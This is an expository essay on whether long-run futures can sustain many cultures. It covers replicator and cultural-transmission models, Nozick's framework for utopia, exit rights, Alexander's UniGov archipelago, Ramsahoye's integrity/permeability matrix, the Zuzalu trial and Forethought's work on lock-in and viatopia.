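# Stable Multi-Culture Equilibria: Long-Run Futures That Keep Many Cultures and Value Systems

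## What a stable future with many cultures means

A stable multi-culture equilibrium is a lasting state of civilisation in which several cultures persist despite small disturbances. A culture here is a body of values, norms and practices that a group passes on to its new members. Several fields are relevant to whether such a state is possible. Political philosophers ask what rules could let people with opposed ideals share a world, and economists and anthropologists model how cultures spread and disappear. More recently, writers on long-term strategy have asked which states of the world could last for thousands or millions of years. One of them, Ramsahoye (2026), proposes "multi-cultural equilibria" in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* as a goal for the design of civilisation.

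Five thousand years from now, the world might have a few dozen cultures on Earth and in settlements beyond it. One could be a federation of farming villages that lives by religious law, and another a chain of trading cities where hardly anyone keeps their parents' faith or occupation. In a third, people could spend most of their lives in monastic study. These societies would trade, quarrel and copy each other's music, and thousands of people would move between them every year, but none would have absorbed the rest.

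A world that still has many cultures after five thousand years, roughly the length of written history, needs an explanation, because even a very small advantage would have had time to add up. If one culture had slightly more children than its neighbours, won slightly more converts, or grew slightly richer, it should have taken over long before. So either no culture ever had a lasting advantage, or something kept cancelling it. That might have been a treaty, a power strong enough to enforce one, or distances and defences too great for any conqueror. Cultures might also tend to lose their advantage as they grow.

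### Stable rules, stable cultures, stable variety

This world could be "stable" in three senses. Its shared rules could last, so that a ban on conquest, for example, stays in force for the whole five thousand years, whatever happens to the communities under it. Each culture could last, so that the same peoples exist at the end as at the start. Or variety could last while particular cultures come and go, because new ones form about as fast as old ones dissolve.

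Any of these kinds of stability can hold without the others. Rules that let everyone move freely could survive even if everyone moved into the same culture. Cultures can also outlive the rules around them. Bisin and Verdier (2008), in *Cultural Transmission*, point to Basques, Catalans, Quebecois and the Jews of the diaspora, who kept their languages and customs even as states that did not recognise their distinctness formed around them. Variety can also last through turnover, as it has among living species. Nearly every species that ever existed has died out, yet life is as varied as ever. Which kind of stability matters depends on why one wants variety. Someone who wants a particular people to survive needs that people's culture to last, but someone who wants later generations to have many ways of life to choose from can accept a lot of turnover.

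Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well each community passes on its culture and how easily people and ideas cross the boundaries between communities. If transmission is strong and boundaries are open, many cultures can coexist and still learn from one another. If transmission is weak and boundaries are open, the result is a monoculture, in which one culture has replaced or absorbed the others. If boundaries are closed, communities with strong transmission become sealed enclaves, and those with weak transmission lose their identity, with nothing from outside to revive them.

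Proving that a mixed world would last does not by itself give us a reason to want it. The sealed enclaves would pass any test that only counts surviving cultures, because nothing would threaten any of them, but a dissenter born into a cruel one could not leave. Ramsahoye objects even to a world of pleasant enclaves, arguing that moral progress is impossible if variety lasts forever and no process drops the worse ways of life.

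### Where a civilisation could settle

Writers on long-term strategy more often count centres of power than cultures. Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to reduce suffering in the far future, treats history as a shifting balance of power among value systems. A value system is what an agent or group ultimately wants, whether or not it shares a culture with others. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, Baumann (2019) describes three kinds of steady state in which this balance might stop shifting. In a singleton, one actor holds all the power and shapes the world to its values. In a multipolar outcome, several stable centres of power with different values remain. In extinction, no actors remain.

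A singleton can serve many value systems, for example as a world government that carries out a negotiated agreement among them. Multipolar outcomes range from full cooperation, where all the powers pursue an agreed compromise and share the gains, to standoffs and open conflict. Baumann regards full cooperation as equivalent to a singleton with compromise values. Both would use the world's resources in the same way, but they could fail differently, because a compromise among several powers lasts only while every one of them keeps it, rather than only while a single government does.

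A later essay, Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, turns the classification into a simple model with three dimensions:

- the relative power of the value systems, written as a list of shares that add up to one;
- the degree of cooperation between them, from 0 (every agent acts purely for itself) to 1 (all pursue a perfect compromise);
- the level of technology, from 0 (none, which amounts to extinction) to 1 (every physically possible technology is available).

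A singleton is then a list with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The world of farmers, traders and monks might have thirty entries, none above 0.1, with cooperation at 0.7. Almost any combination could conceivably be a resting point, including a technologically advanced world of uncooperative rivals and a backward one under a single ruler. The model also allows for a civilisation that never reaches a resting point. Its values could cycle or drift without end, much as biological evolution has gone on for billions of years without reaching a fixed distribution of plants and animals.

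Writers disagree about how soon this might happen. In 2019 Baumann guessed that, if humanity survived, the chance of a steady state within a thousand years was below one half, partly because he doubted that advanced artificial intelligence was near. That doubt now looks less justified. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites a forecast that put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2045 at 77 per cent. It argues that AGI could end much of the change seen throughout history, because leaders would no longer have to die and could hand their aims to software whose goals do not change. On that view, the long-run balance among value systems could depend heavily on events within present lifetimes.

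### When a mix of cultures holds

The model leaves open what moves the shares of power. A single formula covers the basic case. Let x be one culture's share of the world, and let g be the rate at which it grows minus the rate at which everyone else grows. Then

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)g

A culture's share of the world, x, grows at the culture's own growth rate minus the world's average rate. If this culture grows at rate r + g and the others at r, the average is r + xg, so the share's proportional growth rate is (1 − x)g. Multiplying by x gives the change in the share itself, x(1 − x)g. The share therefore changes slowly when the culture is tiny, because it has few members to grow from, and when it is nearly universal, because few outsiders remain.

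Biologists call this the replicator equation. It applies whether a culture grows through births or through imitation. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) derives the same equation for genes that reproduce and for people who copy whoever is doing better. The share can be of people, wealth or territory, as long as g measures growth in the same thing.

Suppose first that a culture's growth advantage, g, never changes. Any constant advantage, however small, eventually leads to a monoculture. A culture that starts with 1 per cent of the world and outgrows the rest by 1 per cent a year reaches one half after about 460 years and 99 per cent after about 920. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year, too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime, it reaches 60 per cent after five thousand years.

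A mix is stable only where g changes from positive to negative as the culture's share, x, rises. The culture outgrows the others when its share is below that point and grows more slowly than they do when it is above, so the share returns there after a small disturbance in either direction.

Families can produce this pattern. In the model that Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe, parents try to pass on their own culture, and a child whose parents fail picks up the culture of a random adult. Parents in a large majority can relax, since a random adult will probably share their culture anyway, while minority parents have to work at it. Say that the parents' success rate is 0.3 times the share of outsiders in culture A, and 0.2 times the share of outsiders in culture B, because A's parents mind more about losing their children to the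 other side. The difference between the two rates plays the part of g:

| A's share | Success rate of A's parents | Success rate of B's parents | g | A's share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 | rises |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | stays |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.10 | falls |

The population settles at 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B from almost any starting point. The example also shows that the condition can hold when the two cultures are not equally strong and neither has agreed to anything.

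If majority parents try harder than minority parents to pass on their culture, the balance point becomes a tipping point, and whichever culture starts above it eventually replaces the other. Bisin and Verdier report evidence of both patterns. Demand for private religious schooling in the United States falls as a religious minority's share of the population grows, which favours a mix, whereas a study of education in the United Kingdom found that family and surroundings reinforced each other.

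With more than two cultures, the result can still be a mix, though perhaps an unfriendly one. Bisin and Verdier show that if every group minds equally about losing its children to any of the others, all of them survive, in equal shares. But if there is a moderate group between two extremes, and each extreme minds at least twice as much about losing children to the opposite extreme as to the moderates, then the two extremes survive and the moderates, who are best placed to mediate, die out.

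If two cultures have exactly equal prospects (g is zero at every share), nothing restores their shares after a chance shift. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a finite population of this kind, chance alone eventually eliminates one culture, and each culture's probability of being the survivor equals its starting share. Even a stable mix eventually ends, but the average wait before one culture disappears grows exponentially with the size of the population. For billions of people who each choose for themselves, that wait is effectively endless. It could be far shorter if the real units are a dozen states that each convert as a block.

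The formula also has no term for new cultures, and a culture that falls to zero stays there. Over long enough spans, variety with turnover therefore depends on people who are free to found new communities and have somewhere to do it.

### How much to share, and who enforces it

Three terms recur in arguments about how to reach such a world. The first mention of a singleton above used Baumann's sense of the word, which is narrower than Nick Bostrom's original one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone follows and that rewards its followers enough to enforce itself. Bostrom adds that a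 singleton may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton is therefore compatible with many cultures, and having many rival states does not guarantee more than one culture.

Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Forethought considers "cannot" slightly too strong, since rulers who could change course but never do would have much the same effect. It prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in when most of the uncertainty about its long-run form disappears. By either definition, a world of many cultures whose rules last for millennia contains some lock-in, though the rules may be narrow and the values of the communities under them may stay open to change. For example, Forethought describes how two countries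 might fix a treaty in place by building all their police and military AI systems to obey it.

Existential security is a lasting state in which the total remaining risk of existential catastrophe is low. An existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. *What is existential security?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The total matters because even a small constant risk adds up over the centuries. A world whose cultures were perfectly balanced but fought a potentially ruinous war every few hundred years would not have existential security.

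Four views of how today's rival societies could reach a future worth having differ on how much everyone must share and who enforces it. Supporters of a shared framework want a few common rules, above all a right of exit (a person's freedom to leave one community for another, or to help found a new one), and an institution with just enough power to uphold them. Others want states to cooperate first on preventing existential catastrophe and leave the remaining questions for later. Advocates of a singleton (a world order with one highest authority) or of a shared morality want the most agreement, either enforced by that authority or based on convictions so widespread that enforcement hardly matters. Defenders of continued competition want the least agreement and rely on rival cultures to check and correct one another.

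In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition can lead to an outcome almost no one would have chosen, as it probably did when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers despite worse food and more disease. This is a reason to take enforcement seriously. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. The last needs no common enforcer. Communities that no one can conquer may be able to ignore the pressure to keep up with rivals, and Forethought suggests that star systems might be defensible enough for their first owners to hold them indefinitely. There would then be almost no military pressure to change how the systems were divided, and the initial division, fair or not, could last as long as the owners wished.

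## A shared framework of self-governing communities

Supporters of a shared framework want communities to govern themselves under a few common rules. The first is a right of exit, meant to help people born into a culture that is wrong for them. Defensible borders might preserve many cultures without any common rules, but they would not help these people. The philosopher Robert Nozick makes the best-known case for self-governing communities under such rules in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. In this chapter he tries to show that such a state could also be inspiring, because people with very different ideals could all pursue them under it.

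### Nozick's thought experiment

Imagine you could create any world you liked, with any inhabitants, and live in it. Everyone in it has the same power, so anyone who prefers a different world can create it and move there, while yours carries on without them. The inhabitants of the new worlds can leave too. Would people go on creating and abandoning worlds forever, or would some worlds keep all their members?

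Nozick calls a world an "association" if anyone may leave it in this way. He calls a world that holds some of its people back an "east-berlin", after the city whose wall then kept its residents in. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association that they would rather live in. This is a different test from whether a mix of cultures recovers after a disturbance.

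No stable association can have a tyrant. If you created a world in which everyone else worked for you, they would all do better in a copy of it without you, and they would move there. The same goes for any group that exploits the rest. In general, an association is unstable if any group of its members could all do better by leaving to form their own. Economists use a closely related test to define the "core" of an economy, which is the set of arrangements in which no group could make all its members better off by withdrawing.

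The threat of leaving also determines what each member receives. Suppose a village of ten people produces 100 units of whatever its members value, and would produce 90 without its doctor. The other nine will not give her more than 10, because beyond that they would be better off without her. If they offer her only 6, a similar village can offer 7 and still gain from her arrival, and another can offer 8. Because she can imagine as many villages as she likes, the bidding continues until she receives close to 10. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives his or her marginal contribution, the difference that the person's presence makes to the others.

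He offers this as an intuitive argument and does not claim to have proved that stable associations exist. In one of his examples, a community's total output is the square of its membership. Ten people produce 100 and eleven produce 121, so an equal share rises from 10 to 11, and everyone keeps moving to larger communities. Such a community also could not pay each member what they contribute. If one of the ten left, output would fall from 100 to 81, so each member contributes 19, and paying all ten that amount would take 190, more than the 100 they produce. The conclusion about pay therefore holds only if communities stop gaining from size at some point.

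A creator could also imagine inhabitants whose greatest wish is to be the creator's slaves, and who would never leave, whatever other worlds offered. Nozick therefore forbids creators to describe inhabitants in a way that makes their devotion follow, either logically or through any cause the creator knows about. He does allow everyone in a world to share a general principle, such as equal division. Members who all accept that principle receive equal shares instead of their marginal contributions, and anyone who disagrees can move. A commune can then be as stable as a market town, but so can some terrible communities, since Nozick admits that a principle everyone accepts might still be "quite atrocious".

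The model favours variety inside communities as well as between them. People can gain a great deal from living among others whose talents they lack, often without making those others worse off. Nozick writes that "no one will choose to be a queen bee," since people would rather have gifted neighbours than be the only gifted person in town.

### From imagined worlds to real communities

The closest real-world version of this model is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and try to reshape. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. It falls short of the thought experiment in several ways. People cannot create the neighbours they want, and someone who wants to found a community may not find enough like-minded people. Communities affect one another, so they need defences and some way to settle disputes. Moving costs money, as does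 finding out where to move, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

These gaps matter because an arrangement that meets most of the conditions for an ideal is not always better than one that meets few of them. Nozick therefore gives separate reasons for the framework. The simplest is that people differ. He asks the reader to describe the one society that would be best for several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and Gandhi. The reader would have to decide whether it would be urban or rural, and whether it would have marriage, religion or private property. Even people who share values weigh them differently, and a range of communities lets more of them come close to the balance they prefer.

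Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, people would still have to find out what it is. One method is to draw up a plan, which Nozick compares to cavemen sitting down to design the best possible society for all time. The other is to let people try many communities and leave or change the ones they dislike, so that bad ones shrink and others copy the good ones. Recognising a bad community takes less knowledge than designing a good one. Trying out communities also has an advantage over biological evolution, because people keep records and can return to an abandoned idea when conditions change.

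That is a strong argument for experimentation, but it supports lasting variety only if the experiments do not all converge on the same way of life. Nozick would accept a monoculture if everyone freely chose it.

The framework's greatest political strength is that people with opposed ideals can agree to it. Nozick distinguishes three attitudes people can take toward their own vision of a good society. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone to live by it. Missionary utopians want everyone to live by it, but only if persuaded. Existential utopians want it to exist somewhere, so that those who wish can join. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries can support it because they want converts to join willingly. Imperialists will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

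Ramsahoye suggests that even expansionist cultures might accept such a settlement, since a secure territory of their own is better than a war they could lose. They might also accept it in bad faith and wait until they were stronger. Missionaries are a slower threat to variety, and the rules allow their work. A faith that gains slightly more converts than it loses every year could eventually become universal.

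Communities within the framework need not be liberal. They may ban books, regulate sex or hold all property in common, and a kibbutz may require a member who wants to keep his own wages to leave. Nozick denies nations these powers. His main reason is that people in a small community cannot avoid one another's conduct, whereas citizens of a nation need never meet the people whose conduct offends them. This reasoning suits a village better than a culture with a hundred million members, which would in effect be a nation. Communities that large must either grant the freedoms Nozick demands of nations, and perhaps lose what makes them distinct, or claim powers he thought only small communities should have.

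The framework also involves some lock-in. Nozick leaves most of its details open to improvement, but he wants its voluntary character fixed for good. He would let individuals sign away their own freedom, even by selling themselves into slavery, but not anyone else's. If an entire generation signed its freedom away, the framework would lapse only until the next generation came of age.

### How much the common authority has to do

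The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants even fewer common rules. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a group of islands, each a community that must tolerate the others. People may associate with whomever they like and may leave any community. Outsiders have no authority to make a community liberal, even one that treats its members harshly. Kukathas accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but he denies that this makes them unfree to go.

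The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that many of the people who most need the right to leave their community are the least able to use it. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, grow up believing that their place is in the home, and marry young, often to a husband their parents chose. A woman who leaves may lose her children and everyone she knows. Okin added that people who cannot credibly threaten to leave have less influence if they stay, so the men who could leave also get more say over the rules.

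Her objection undermines Nozick's reasoning about pay. Suppose another village would give the doctor 10, but she would lose the equivalent of 8 by leaving. Her own village can then keep her for anything above 2. The harder it is for members to leave, the worse a community can treat them, and it can make leaving harder by keeping them poor, uneducated or dependent. A defender of Kukathas could reply that an authority with the power to reform every family in the world would be more dangerous than any one community. The defender would then be arguing about which danger is worse, and conceding that a right to leave will not by itself protect everyone.

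Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, would give the common authority a much larger role. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he notes that freedom of religion let Catholics and Protestants stop fighting without first agreeing on who was right. But he argues that the broader liberal rule, that people may do as they like unless they harm others, is hard to apply because almost anything can harm others indirectly. Tobacco advertisements, for example, don't injure or rob anyone, but they lead more people to smoke. Letting governments act against such indirect harms gives every group a reason to seize power and ban what it dislikes, while forbidding them to act leaves people who want a more protective or more virtuous community unable to have one. Alexander would let these people found their own community and enforce its standards on those who join.

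He imagines that a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to settle one. To hold the resulting world together, the wizard and the settlers set up a united government, UniGov, with these duties:

- It prevents war. Every community contributes to an army, which defeats anyone who invades another community.
- It stops communities from damaging one another in other ways, for example through carbon emissions, by force if they refuse to stop.
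- It lets each community decide how much outside media and information to admit, and prevents others from imposing more.
- It guarantees exit. Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and receive free passage to another community, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to prevent this.
- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and its teachers give every child a class on the other communities, a basic picture of the world and directions for leaving.
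- It runs a capital that admits anyone, and it provides a ship to any group with enough support to found a new community.
- It collects taxes, including extra tax from people who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

According to Alexander, UniGov does "very very little". That is true by the standards of a modern state, but UniGov would still have officials in every community and decide what counts as abuse and what a fair picture of the world includes. In his main example, conservative Christians found a community and then have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. They could keep out every foreign film but would still have to let in the teacher who tells her about the lesbian community on the next island.

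Children are the main reason the common authority cannot be as small as Nozick hoped. His thought experiment forbids anyone to create people who are bound to want the world they are in. Parents and teachers do a milder version of this all the time by raising children to want their own culture's way of life, and no culture could survive if they stopped. If they may do it without limit, hardly anyone will want to leave, and the right of exit will protect almost nobody. But if a common authority sets limits, it has to decide what every child in the world must learn, and a culture that depends on keeping its children ignorant of the alternatives will probably shrink. Nozick recognises this conflict but does not resolve it. He says that someone must ensure children know what else exists, and notes that parents may not want them to hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

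The class Alexander proposes is probably close to the minimum needed to give children a real choice. Okin's argument suggests that they would also need enough schooling to earn a living elsewhere. Each such requirement makes leaving a more realistic option, but it also makes the communities more alike.

### Leaving, and having somewhere to go

Adults also find it hard to leave. Nozick grants that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker answer to a complaint than "don't join", because people put down roots, make friends and help to build the places where they live. As a remedy, he suggests that new members could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community later changes its rules, and could use the money to move. This would help people who choose their community as adults, but most people would be born into theirs and would not have signed such a contract.

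Some people who leave would also owe something to their old community. It might have trained a surgeon on the understanding that she would work there, or might want to punish someone for a crime before he goes. Nozick raises such cases without settling them. Alexander's tax would address the surgeon's case, but it could also make the lesbian daughter subsidise the community that oppressed her. He suggests that in cases like hers the money could go to UniGov instead.

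Alexander doubts that many people would use the right to leave. Americans who dislike their government's policies could move to Canada, and those who dislike their state's could move to another state, but few do either for political reasons. Family, friends, property and work keep most people where they are.

A right of exit can still protect people who never use it. If a factory owner has to treat all workers alike, the few who are ready to leave can win better conditions for the rest. Alexander makes a similar point about employers who lose workers to the factory down the road. The protection fails where a community can treat its members differently, for instance by being generous to mobile young men and hard on their wives. Low migration between rich and fairly similar places is also weak evidence of how people respond to real oppression. Alexander mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe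 for America and the black Americans who moved from the South to the North.

The migrants in these examples had somewhere to go. Alexander's settlers arrive on empty islands, and he concedes that the real world has no such frontier. Ramsahoye likewise complains that existing states own nearly all the land, so people who dislike every existing society cannot start another. The closest substitute is a charter city, a new city that a government allows to run under its own rules. Space might eventually provide more room, but the distances that would keep settlements independent would also make them expensive to leave.

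Someone also has to enforce the rules. Nozick gives a central authority the tasks of preventing conquest, settling disputes between communities and protecting people who want to leave. He sets aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough to do this, because he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances. Alexander avoids it too, because his wizard has no wish to rule. This is the most serious gap in the case for a framework. An army that can defeat any community can also conquer it, and a central authority that no member could overthrow would be close to a singleton, even if it passed few laws.

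The danger from the enforcer depends partly on how unequal the communities are in military power. Suppose, for simplicity, that the side with more military power always wins. If thirty communities each hold 3 per cent of the world's military power, an army with the remaining 10 per cent could defeat any three of them but would lose to four. It could stop any single community from breaking the rules, and four communities together could stop the army from breaking them. But if one community holds 40 per cent, the army needs more than 40 per cent to contain it, which leaves less than 20 per cent for all the others. Those others could restrain the army only with the large community's help. Enforcing a few common rules is therefore much safer in a world of many small powers than in today's world, which has a few very large ones.

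### Boundaries that protect and boundaries that trap

Many of these difficulties arise at the boundary between communities. In 2020 the economist Robin Hanson divided the design of a utopia into three parts, which he called garden, world and wall. The garden is the community's inner life. The world is the larger order the community belongs to, including all its attempts at common action. The wall is how the community deals with outsiders.

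Hanson thought he could say little in general about gardens, because so much depends on who lives in them, and that plenty of people were already competing to design the world. He thought walls were more promising, since communities with very different gardens could use much the same wall. He favoured simple dealings at arm's length, such as paying outsiders for results, because neither side then has to share or even understand the other's values.

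Ramsahoye's classification of possible futures builds on Hanson's division. How well a community passes on its culture, which Ramsahoye calls cultural integrity, describes the garden, and the openness of its boundary, or membrane permeability, describes the wall. The four outcomes have these names:

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: distinct communities that nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities that stay in contact |
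| **Low integrity** | Cultural collapse: closed communities that have lost their identity | Monocultural takeover: one culture absorbs the rest |

Meta-utopian uplift, the outcome Ramsahoye favours, takes its name from Nozick, who called his framework a "meta-utopia", a setting in which people can try out utopias. Ramsahoye describes several routes to a monocultural takeover. A state with a decisive lead in AI could impose its culture on the rest, a set of ideas could spread because it was unusually good at spreading, or everyone could willingly adopt the same attractive vision. Enclosure could result if governments used AI to screen everything that crossed their borders. They might also design citizens who never wanted to leave, a possibility Nozick had to rule out in his thought experiment.

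Ramsahoye compares cultural collapse to medieval Europe after the fall of Rome, but argues that closed borders would rule out a recovery like Europe's, which eventually came through contact with Islamic and Byzantine scholars. Ramsahoye also describes a fifth, mixed condition in which rival cultures compete for survival and supremacy, and sees much of it in the present world. The present also resembles enclosure in many ways, since states restrict migration and leave no land for new societies.

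In one subsection of the paper, Aaron Aggarwal describes the "symmetry problem". A community that fears a takeover by an expansionist culture will want to control what its members read and whom they meet. These controls also stop members from learning about other ways of life, silence dissent and make it harder to leave. Relaxing them gives members more freedom but can let the expansionist culture in. Aggarwal argues that open and distinct communities can coexist only if their defences can be selective, and considers it an open question whether they can be.

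Alexander's rules suggest how a community could defend itself selectively, by separately controlling the kinds of movement that "permeability" combines. In his archipelago, people may always leave, but each community decides which immigrants and media to admit. This can keep a hostile culture out without locking anyone in. Each community must still let in some information, because people who never hear about other communities will not know that they might prefer one. Free exit can also empty a community, whatever it does about foreign media. If a third of each generation leaves and no one joins, couples must raise three children on average for two to stay.

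The matrix helps organise these problems, but it is a conceptual proposal without data. Ramsahoye offers no way to measure integrity or permeability, and no estimate of how much of either a community needs. The two may also affect each other. Contact with outsiders could weaken a tradition, or it could make parents work harder to pass it on, as minority parents do in Bisin and Verdier's model. Whether a world can have high integrity and high permeability at once depends on which effect is stronger, and we cannot learn that from the matrix. Conquest does not fit into the matrix, since an army can impose one culture on communities that have strong traditions and closed borders.

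The institutions that Ramsahoye recommends would also do far more than Nozick's. They include a democratic world federation, which would follow a stage devoted to survival, and non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. The federation would limit the spread of expansionist cultures, and if ideas proved easier to spread than to resist, it would exclude those cultures or possibly even eliminate them. Someone would have to decide which cultures counted as expansionist, and members of every missionary religion would have reason to worry about that decision. A framework that threatened missionaries would lose many of the people whom Nozick expected to support it.

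### A two-month trial

Nobody has tried such a framework on a whole society, but enthusiasts have started small communities. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reviews several of these attempts in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025). In 2023 he brought about 200 people to Montenegro to spend two months in a temporary town called Zuzalu. They came from communities interested in Ethereum, longevity, rationalism and AI.

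Two hundred people were enough for smaller groups to form around research, cooking or exercise. Two months was long enough for the town to feel like ordinary life, which a week-long event never does. Other organisers then set up temporary towns. Vitalia, a successor focused on longevity, split into two communities. This is Nozick's process on a very small scale, in which people who are unhappy in one community are free to start a variation on it.

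Over time, however, Buterin noticed the temporary towns becoming smaller, shorter-lived and more generic, and he feared they would end up as little more than conferences. Their organisers also tended to drop two of the movement's early aims, legal autonomy and new forms of government, because people who will go home in a month have little use for either. A month is also too short to build much. Buterin admires ShanhaiWoo, another successor, for trying to create distinctive surroundings, but with only forty days it often had to use paper and cardboard.

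He now argues for permanent sites. A few thousand people may be enough for one, judging by Longyearbyen, an Arctic town of 2,600 with a school, a hospital, an airport and about ten restaurants. He thought Próspera, a self-governing zone in Honduras with around 100 residents, was too small. Land is easier to get if founders do not insist on full independence. Governments rarely give up sovereignty over territory, but some will let a zone have its own rules in return for a share of the benefits. Próspera, for example, pays Honduras 12 per cent of its tax revenue.

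Zuzalu is weak evidence about the long run. Its residents were volunteers with homes to return to, and two months is too short to raise a child or to learn who would find it hard to leave. But the trial does point to a tension in Nozick's framework between making communities distinctive and keeping them easy to leave. People could leave Zuzalu easily because they had invested little in it, and for the same reason it had little culture of its own. The farms, buildings and shared habits that Buterin wants for permanent communities would make them more distinctive, but would also give people more to lose by leaving.

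Close-knit communities of this kind remain rare even where the law permits them. Alexander, whom Buterin quotes at length, thinks that people are not yet rich enough to build them and move to them. Buterin puts more weight on the effort it takes to found them. Investors have made it almost routine to start a company, but a good culture earns nobody much money and is hard to copy. He does not expect most people ever to live in such communities, but he hopes for more choice of both laws and ways of life. Hanson, in *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, replies that Buterin still underestimates the problem. He considers differences in food and clothes shallow, though they let people enjoy an identity of their own. If free communities tend to produce that kind of variety, a framework could fill up with communities that look different but whose members want the same things.

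## Agreement on survival first, with the rest left open

A shared framework would require today's rival powers to agree on many things at once, including who may leave a community, what its children must learn and who commands the army. Some writers on long-term strategy would start with a narrower agreement to prevent disasters such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Hardly anyone wants these, whatever they want the world to look like in a thousand years. By cooperating on this, rival cultures could postpone the questions that divide them until everyone was safer and knew more.

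### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", is his word for a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should go, but they can tell that higher ground would help because they could survey the terrain from there.

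The notes to another edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, give an exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well history could go, judged from today. Suppose that outcome scores 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. If half of the remaining 40 per cent were a future worth −50, the expected value would drop to 44 and the society would not qualify. A good waystation therefore has to limit the risk of terrible futures as well as keep excellent ones possible.

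MacAskill contrasts this approach with two older ones. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, but their descendants have usually found these ideals appalling. Piecemeal reformers, following the philosopher Karl Popper, distrust grand visions and solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill has more sympathy for them but thinks they have no way to choose between large problems that arrive together. For example, faster progress in AI might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a catastrophe.

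In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host asked whether viatopia was vacuous, since everyone wants to be on the way to somewhere good. MacAskill replied that it is deliberately a framework for thinking, but that it does change what one would do. A utopian might build a powerful AI that pursues one favoured moral theory, then hand the world over to that AI. A reformer might rush to build AI because it could soon end much disease and poverty. Someone aiming for viatopia would reject the handover and accept some delay in AI's benefits to avoid locking in a bad future.

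To describe a good waystation, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would help a society whatever future its members hope for. His provisional list has five:

- plenty of material wealth;
- advanced science and technology;
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off;
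- the means to benefit from trade;
- a very small risk of catastrophe.

A society also has to be able to guide its own future. MacAskill wants it to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. He no longer assumes that the waystation must last a long time, because advanced AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years.

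### From security to synthesis

In Ramsahoye's sequence, the present world, a mixture of good and bad societies, would first reach viatopia, which Ramsahoye takes to mean the minimum coordination needed for existential security. This is narrower than MacAskill's definition, since a society could be safe from catastrophe and still be heading for a mediocre future. Next would come meta-utopia, a lasting balance between many cultures. The last stage, which might never arrive, is "syntopia", in which humanity freely converges on one morality and one culture that draws on all the others.

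Ramsahoye says that people in a syntopia would still live in many different ways, moving between them over very long lifetimes. But if everyone shared a single morality, the syntopia would be a monoculture in the sense that matters most to people who want value systems to differ. Ramsahoye also warns that a blend acceptable to every existing culture could leave out values that nobody holds yet. Any synthesis would run that risk, so a civilisation with a stable mix of cultures would have some reason to keep that mix rather than try to merge them.

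### Why full agreement is unlikely

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that careful reflection would eventually lead everyone to the same values. If it did, a plural world would need to last only until they agreed.

Today, people with very different outlooks nearly all want health, wealth and control over their own lives. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate aims. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But if they could redesign human life, the first might aim for unbroken bliss in which people hardly desired anything, and the second would see little value in that.

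Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Under intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

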